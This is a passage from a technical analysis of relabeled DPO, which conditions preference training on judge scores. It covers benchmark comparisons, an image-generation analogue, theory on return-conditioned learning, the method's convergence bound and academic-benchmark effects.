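| Relabeled DPO | 48.2 |

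Four other methods scored between 26.9 and 31.3. Apart from RPO and the two DPO results, the figures come from Meng and colleagues, who measured a win rate of 26.0 for the untrained Llama model. Zhang and colleagues measured 22.92 for the same model. The 3.5-point lead over SimPO is only slightly larger than that difference. Zhang and colleagues also used only 19,800 of UltraFeedback's prompts for their runs.

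RPO is the most relevant rival method because NVIDIA designed it to prevent unlearning. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own implementation, and it did badly on UltraFeedback. Qwen2 scored 20.29 with RPO and 31.17 with relabeled DPO, while Gemma scored 43.14 and 59.27. They probably chose poor settings for RPO, since it left both models worse than before training and NVIDIA's researchers had found it about as good as DPO. Zhang and colleagues don't report how they set RPO's factor for converting judge scores into implicit reward. The comparison shows that relabeling works without such a factor, but not that it beats a well-tuned RPO.

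Zhang and colleagues also compared relabeling with methods that already use scores. For this comparison, they started from Zephyr-SFT, a weaker model without preference training, and used UltraFeedback. Directional preference alignment (DPA) specifies the desired balance between helpfulness and verbosity in the prompt and fine-tunes the model on its best responses. NCA and InfoNCA include the scores in the loss.

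| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.21 | 893 |
| DPA | 11.13 | 1,671 |
| NCA, preferences only | 11.50 | 1,287 |
| Plain DPO | 11.60 | 1,240 |
| NCA, scores | 12.87 | 1,364 |
| InfoNCA, preferences only | 13.68 | 1,449 |
| InfoNCA, scores | 14.83 | 1,338 |
| Relabeled DPO | 16.66 | 1,812 |

Only an uncorrected win rate is available for SteerLM, which fine-tunes on responses with their ratings in the prompt. It is 8.21, compared with 8.58 for plain DPO and 13.37 for relabeled DPO. This agrees with the earlier evidence that putting a score in the prompt works better when combined with comparisons. However, SteerLM and DPA are meant to let users choose among different kinds of response, so a single overall win rate doesn't measure everything they offer.

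Relabeled DPO scored 1.83 points higher than InfoNCA with scores, and its responses are 35% longer. InfoNCA without scores should be the same as DPO when there are only two responses, yet it scored 2.08 points higher than DPO in this table. If differences in implementation can produce a gap of that size, the 1.83-point lead isn't conclusive.

Using scores improved results by 1.37 points with NCA and 1.15 points with InfoNCA. Relabeling improved on plain DPO by 5.06 points. Scores therefore seem to help, and putting them in the prompt worked better here than putting them in the loss, though the longer responses may have contributed.

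### Five scores in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues got their best result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a win rate of 56.57, with five of ArmoRM's attribute scores in the prompt. They chose the five attributes with the largest average weight on UltraFeedback: complexity, instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and depth. SimPO, which was also trained on responses that the same model generated and ArmoRM ranked, reached 53.70.

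Relabeling with a single score would not have beaten SimPO. The win rate was 7.84 points higher with the five attributes than with ArmoRM's overall score alone. The attributes may help because they are more informative. Two responses can both have an overall score of 7 even if one is thorough but ignores part of the question and the other answers exactly what was asked but is shallow. With five scores, the model can connect each number to a narrower set of features.

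This result is further evidence against the idea that relabeling works mainly by keeping good rejected responses. Zhang and colleagues say they followed their earlier procedure for ArmoRM, which used only the chosen responses' scores as goals. If they did, their best Llama model had no reversed pairs in its training data.

The paper doesn't report how the plain DPO model does when the prompt asks for top marks on all five attributes. Such a prompt describes a good answer in more detail than "overall score: 10" does, so it might improve the responses even without relabeling. Combining relabeling with SimPO would also be useful, since relabeling changes only the data and should work with any loss for preference pairs.

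### Follow-up work and a parallel test with images

No other group seems to have published an attempt to reproduce these results with language models. Later papers on preference data, such as *Less is More* (2025) and *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), cite the method. But *LSC-DPO* does not include relabeled DPO among the ten other preference methods it compares with its own on UltraFeedback.

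The closest independent evidence comes from image generation. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim et al., 2025) describes a problem much like unlearning. A person may prefer one image overall even though the other is more beautiful, and DPO then trains the model away from whatever made the rejected image beautiful. The paper calls such a pair a conflict.

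Their solution, multi-reward conditional DPO, gives the model a label of "win", "lose" or "tie" for each image on five criteria. One criterion is the person's choice, and the others come from automatic scorers of beauty, overall quality and fit with the prompt. The model trains on every pair in both directions, with the labels reversed the second time. This resembles relabeling, except that the labels show only how an image compares with the other one in its pair, not how good it is.

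Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on several versions of the data. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the trained model's image beat the original model's, averaged over six automatic scorers.

| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 66.7% |
| Conditional DPO, human choice only | 73.5% |
| DPO, pairs without conflicts | 78.7% |
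| Conditional DPO, five criteria | 81.1% |
| DPO, only conflicts | 59.0% |
| Conditional DPO, five criteria, only conflicts | 77.0% |

The bottom two rows are the best evidence for conditioning. On pairs where each image was better in some respect, conditioning raised the win rate by 18 points. The model also did well when the prompt asked for a win on all five criteria, a combination that never occurs in those pairs.

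But plain DPO on pairs without conflicts achieved about four-fifths of the improvement, so conflicts account for less of the overall gain than it might seem from these two rows. Four of the six scorers also supplied training labels, which makes the other two a fairer test. Conditional DPO beat filtered DPO by 82.9% to 79.2% on one of them and practically tied with it on the other, at 76.7% to 76.6%.

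Jang and colleagues also report a more direct sign of unlearning. On pairs where the person had rejected the more beautiful image, plain DPO's implicit reward was higher for that image only 35% of the time. This is hard to avoid, because any model that learns the person's choices on these pairs will rank the less beautiful image higher. Yet the images generated after plain DPO scored higher on beauty than the original model's for 62.6% of prompts, and even after training only on conflicts they did so for 57.0%.

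The second row of the table is the most informative for relabeling because its condition contained only the human choice, which plain DPO already uses. The average win rate still rose from 66.7% to 73.5%, nearly half of the total gain. This resembles the missing language-model experiment in which every chosen response would get a 10 and every rejected response a 1. The result can't settle the question for text, because Jang and colleagues also added new components to the network, fine-tuned them before DPO, and steered the model away from the "lose" condition when generating images. But it suggests that training a model to produce both winners and losers on request can help even when the labels don't indicate how good the loser was.

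## Does relabeling help a model generalize?

Zhang and colleagues argue that relabeling helps a model generalize, mainly in the sense that it can write better responses than most of those in its training data when prompted for a response that scores 10. A model can also generalize by doing well on unfamiliar prompts, or by keeping skills that the preference data don't train, such as math. A method could achieve any of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

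### Asking for a 6, an 8 or a 10

Zhang and colleagues tested a Qwen2-7B-Instruct model trained on relabeled pairs, changing only the goal score in the prompt. The table shows its win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and those of the model trained on plain pairs.

| Training data | Goal in the prompt | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeled | 10 | 31.17 | 27.58 |
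| Relabeled | 8 | 28.66 | 25.57 |
| Relabeled | 6 | 25.56 | 18.88 |
| Plain pairs | 10 | 24.44 | 20.75 |
| Plain pairs | None | 21.46 | 19.35 |

The win rate rises with the goal score, so the model has learned something about what the score means. But even with a goal of 6, the model beats plain DPO by 4.10 points after length correction, which is 42% of the full gain. A score of 6 is well inside the training range, so this part of the gain can't come from extrapolating beyond the best responses.

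That 42% is probably too high. Without the length correction, the relabeled model does slightly worse at a goal of 6 than plain DPO. If the plain DPO model also gets a prompt asking for a 10, the relabeled model's length-corrected lead at a goal of 6 shrinks to 1.12 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The model follows the goal only loosely. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response that deserves a 10 beats one that deserves a 6 98% of the time. The win rates suggest a much smaller difference. Raising the goal from 6 to 10 increases the log-odds of beating the baseline by 0.28, or by 0.49 without the length correction. If one point of judge score equals one unit of reward, asking for 4 more points made the responses better by about half a point at most. (This is a rough figure, because averaging over easy and hard prompts makes differences look smaller.)

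None of these results show whether the responses a model writes when given a goal score of 10 are better than its training data. AlpacaEval compares them with GPT-4 Turbo's responses, not UltraFeedback's. Even before preference training, Qwen2 may have written better responses than many of the models in UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback's scale goes up to 10, so a model could also do well at that goal by learning from the few top-scoring responses it had seen.

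### A test with the best responses removed

Researchers could test extrapolation directly by removing every response scored 9 or 10 before training. UltraFeedback has four responses per instruction, so they could form new pairs wherever at least two lower-scoring responses remain. They would relabel these pairs, train a model on them, and ask it for responses with scores of 8, 9 and 10 on new prompts. A judge that did not score the training data would grade these responses, along with a sample of the training responses for comparison.

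If responses to a goal of 10 scored higher than responses to a goal of 8, the highest goal in the training data, the model would have continued the trend from the lower goals. Otherwise, it would be treating goals it wasn't trained on like a goal of 8.

The test would also need a model trained with plain DPO on the same reduced data, because relabeling isn't the only way a model can become better than the responses it trains on. In the delta learning experiments by Geng and colleagues, plain DPO improved a model by training it on responses worse than its own. A third model, trained on relabeled data with the same number of pairs removed at random, would show how much of any decline came from having less data.

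In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed high-scoring rejected responses as goals, but they kept high-scoring chosen responses in the data, so the model could still learn from those.

The closest existing evidence comes from an image generator that Jang and colleagues trained only on pairs in which neither image won on all five criteria. It still did well when asked to win on all five. However, it had seen wins on each criterion separately, and combining familiar conditions may be easier than going beyond the highest score in the data.

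### Imitating success

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a similar question for longer: when does a model improve by learning what it did on its best attempts? Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyzes the simplest case, in which developers collect attempts, keep the successful ones and train a model to imitate them. Applied to whole responses, perfect imitation gives

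$$\pi_+(y\mid x)=\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\frac{P(\text{success}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{success}\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model that produced the data. Suppose that model gives careful answers half the time, of which 80% are correct, and hasty answers half the time, of which 40% are correct. Overall, 60% of its answers are correct, and two-thirds of the correct ones are careful. A model that imitates the correct answers will therefore be careful two-thirds of the time and correct 67% of the time.

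Russo proves that the size of this improvement depends on how much the chance of success varies between actions. In the example, the chance of success has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the relative improvement is $(0.2/0.6)^2$, or 11%. Perfect imitation never makes the model worse, but it helps little when the actions are nearly equal. With two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

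It can't produce anything new either. The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so a response that $\pi_0$ never gives still has probability zero. The improvement comes from giving the better existing responses more often. A real language model doesn't imitate perfectly and might generalize beyond its examples, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

The guarantee doesn't directly apply to relabeled DPO. It covers improvement over whatever produced the data, which for UltraFeedback is a mix of 17 models, some of them weak. A model could improve on that mix and still be worse than Qwen2.

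DPO also compares responses instead of imitating them, so if careful answers always won under a high goal, it would keep increasing their odds rather than stopping at two-thirds. This could improve the model more, but without the protection against getting worse.

Using many goals is another difference, because the guarantee is for a single definition of success. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022), Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues found that labeling each attempt with the outcome it achieved and then imitating it doesn't necessarily improve the model, although a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

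### Asking for more reward than the data contain

Decision Transformer and similar methods use a total reward, or *return*, as the goal. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) proves that this approach finds a nearly optimal policy under three main conditions. The environment must be almost deterministic, the user must ask for the right return, and the data must include attempts that achieved it.

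Text generation meets the first condition, as Russo notes, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text. The last condition is the problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the error from limited data grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the data that achieves the requested return. If the requested score were 10 and 3% of responses had it, $1/\alpha$ would be about 33. If none did, there would be no bound. The researchers conclude that the best attempts in the dataset fundamentally limit what these methods can achieve.

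They also give a reason for optimism. If a model is simple and well structured enough, it can use low-return examples to learn how to achieve high returns. They tested this by training models to move a point to a target region at the center of a plane. The data came from a random walk that tended toward the top right, and they labeled the same kind of data with three different rewards:

- With a reward that increased gradually toward the target, the return-conditioned models did well, though not as well as a leading method that estimates the value of each action.
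- With a reward only inside the target, they did much worse.
- With a penalty zone around the target, almost no attempt in the data had a positive return, and the models never learned to achieve one.

Judge scores from 1 to 10 are most like the first, gradual reward, because they distinguish a 7 from a 6 and not only a 10 from lower scores. Zhang and colleagues' argument that features learned at lower goals help at higher ones is strongest for this kind of reward. But the gradual reward also made high returns more common in the data, so the experiment shows that models can learn to achieve high returns, but not that they can exceed the highest returns in their training data.

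### High scores due to luck

Asking a model for the top score can lead to a poor average score, even if the data contain the top score. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling problem with three options, each of which appears in a third of the data. One option always pays 1. A second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A model asked for a return of 1 imitates every attempt that earned 1, so it takes the second option a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the attempts that earned 1 leave out the times when the second option lost.

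When a model writes a single response, that response can score high by luck because the judge's scores vary. Suppose the judge always gives sound answers an 8, and gives flashy answers a 10 one time in five and a 5 otherwise, for an average of 6. Every 10 in the data then belongs to a flashy answer. A model that learned to match the requested score would give flashy answers when asked for a 10 and sound answers when asked for an 8, so asking for an 8 would get better answers than asking for a 10.

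Russo shows the same effect in a simulation with 100 options. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1. If success means a reward above 0.8, the reliable option succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so imitating successes favors the reliable option. With a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option succeeds only 1.5% of the time and the volatile one 6%. The best threshold is therefore fairly high, but raising it too far makes the model worse than before.

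Paster and colleagues address this by grouping similar attempts and using each group's average return as the goal. On the puzzle game 2048, this raised performance from 0.57 to 0.81, where 1 is the maximum. Developers who relabel preference pairs could similarly have the judge score each response several times and use the average. That would reduce random errors, but not the judge's consistent preference for flashy answers, if it has one.

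Zhang and colleagues got better results with a goal of 10 than with a goal of 8, so luck doesn't seem to have outweighed the benefits. The difference was only 2.51 points, though, and they don't report results for a goal of 9.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues support their method with a theorem about responses to the top goal. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average goal-conditioned reward of a model's responses at that goal, $\pi^*$ the best possible model and $\hat\pi$ the trained one. With high probability,

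$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\left\{\frac{\sqrt6}{4}\,(1+e^{B})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+\mathrm{KL}\right\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of relabeled pairs, $B$ is the width of the range of possible rewards, and $C$ measures how well the data cover the top goal. The term $\iota$ depends on the complexity of the reward functions considered, and KL measures how far the best model is from the reference model. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of $N$, quadrupling the data halves it if the other terms stay about the same.

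The proof has three main steps:

1. Every model trained with DPO corresponds to a reward function. As the number of pairs grows, a function that fits them must get closer to the true reward differences between the paired responses, at the goals in the data.
2. The coefficient $C$ turns accuracy on those pairs into accuracy at the top goal.
3. An added supervised term raises the probability of a fine-tuned model's responses at the top goal. With this term, training finds the model that does best under the least favorable reward function that still fits the data well, so the model can't exploit errors in an overly optimistic one.

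*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a similar term to DPO to discourage over-optimization when preference data are limited. If the supervised responses come from the reference model, the term becomes a KL penalty for moving away from that model. Zhang and colleagues used DPO without the term in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

The second step is where the theorem assumes what extrapolation would have to prove. Roughly,

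$$C=\sup_{R}\;\frac{\text{error of } R \text{ at the top goal}}{\text{typical error of } R \text{ on the training pairs}}$$

where $R$ ranges over all the reward functions under consideration, and both errors are in the difference between two responses' rewards. Suppose the data contain no goal of 10, and one of these functions is right about every training pair but wrong at a goal of 10. The denominator is then zero, $C$ is infinite, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

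Restricting the form of the reward can rule out such functions. With the squared-difference formula, the advantage of the response scored 9 over the one scored 8 changes linearly with the goal. If every function under consideration has this form, the differences at goals of 8 and 9 determine the difference at 10. But this extrapolation depends on the assumed formula, which a trained language model may not follow. The best response at a goal of 10 may also be unlike any in the data, and the reward function would then have to be right about that response too.

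A separate problem is that the factor $(1+e^B)^2$ makes the bound too large to be useful. On a 1-to-10 scale, the goal-conditioned reward can range from −81 to 0, so $B=81$ and the factor is about $2\times10^{70}$. For a dataset of 120,000 relabeled pairs, the bound would be at least $4\times10^{67}$, although the actual shortfall can't exceed 81. Getting the bound below 81 would take more than $10^{136}$ pairs.

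Rescaling the scores so that the squared differences run from 0 to 1 reduces the factor to about 14. However, the theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. After rescaling, the responses scored 9 and 8 differ by only 1/81 at a goal of 9, so Bradley-Terry predicts that the response scored 9 would win 50.3% of the time, whereas it always wins in the relabeled data. Rescaling therefore makes the bound meaningful, but the theorem's assumption then matches the labels less closely.

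### Prompts outside the preference data

Relabeled models generalize to new prompts in an ordinary sense, because they improved on AlpacaEval instructions that weren't in their training pairs. But most of these instructions are general requests similar to those in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues don't report a controlled test on prompts that differ from the training data, such as leaving out all requests for code and then testing on code.

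Such a test might not go well, because the DPO loss hardly constrains responses outside the data. In Kim and colleagues' simplified analysis, a training step leaves the probabilities of those responses unchanged, so a model that handled them poorly before still does afterward. Any benefit on a new prompt has to come from parameters that the model shares across prompts.

Relabeling adds no new prompts or responses. The model is trained on each pair under at most two of the ten possible goals, but a user's request combines a new prompt with a goal of 10, so the model has to generalize across both prompts and goals. Kim and colleagues recommend adding more high-quality responses and training in several rounds with new data, which would help with the part of the problem that relabeling does not address.

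A separate reward model offers another way to learn from new prompts, because it can score responses that nobody has compared. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* tests this on artificial decision problems, comparing three methods:

- DPO, which trains only on the preference data.
- A reward-model method that also trains on responses the model generates itself.
- A version of that method that adds new prompts without any preference labels.

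The third method did best, even when the researchers gave the model being trained a good representation of the problem. This suggests that a reward model can generalize in ways that DPO doesn't fully use. However, artificial problems leave out much of what a language model already knows before training.

Lin and colleagues found a similar difference with language models. In one experiment, they trained on comparisons of Reddit post summaries and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. In another, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used new responses from two Llama 3 models. In both cases, a DPO-trained model's implicit reward was less accurate than a separate reward model. DPO thus has trouble with new responses as well as new prompts, and relabeling might have the same problems.

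Developers could combine the two approaches by giving new prompts to the model trained on relabeled data and asking for responses that score 10. They would then score the responses with a reward model and add them to the training data with those scores. SteerLM does something similar in its last training step.

### Math, science and other skills

Preference training can make a model worse at tasks that the preference data don't cover, an effect researchers call an *alignment tax*. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with six academic benchmarks: GSM8K (math word problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (multistep reasoning), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods), BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and ARC Challenge (school science). The table shows each model's average score.

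| Model | Before training | Plain DPO | Relabeled DPO | Relabeled minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 49.21 | 50.34 | 50.05 | −0.29 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 53.65 | 53.74 | 54.54 | +0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.78 | 53.50 | 54.37 | +0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 58.02 | 59.22 | 59.75 | +0.53 |
| SPPO | 57.77 | 58.77 | 59.55 | +0.78 |

These tests have known correct answers, so a model doesn't score higher for matching GPT-4's taste or writing longer responses. Relabeling did slightly better than plain DPO for four of the five models. But plain DPO had also raised every model's average, so relabeling had little overall damage to prevent.

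Most of the advantage comes from two benchmarks. Averaged over the five models, relabeling beat plain DPO by 1.75 points on TruthfulQA and 1.11 on MuSR, while the differences on the other four ranged from −0.18 to +0.44. Llama's gain comes entirely from TruthfulQA, where relabeling scored 6.71 points higher than plain DPO, while on the other five benchmarks relabeling averaged 0.3 points lower. Without margins of error, such small differences are weak evidence that relabeling improves a model's skills in general.

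GPQA is the only benchmark where plain DPO consistently hurt performance, lowering four models' scores and leaving Qwen2's unchanged. Relabeling reversed the loss for SPPO and most of the loss for Gemma, but increased the loss for Mistral and Llama. Relabeling therefore doesn't reliably protect skills that plain DPO weakens.

The academic scores also support the earlier suggestion that Gemma did worse on Arena-Hard after plain DPO because its answers were shorter. If plain DPO had made the model much less capable, its academic average and its GSM8K score should have fallen too, but they rose by 1.2 and 2.0 points.
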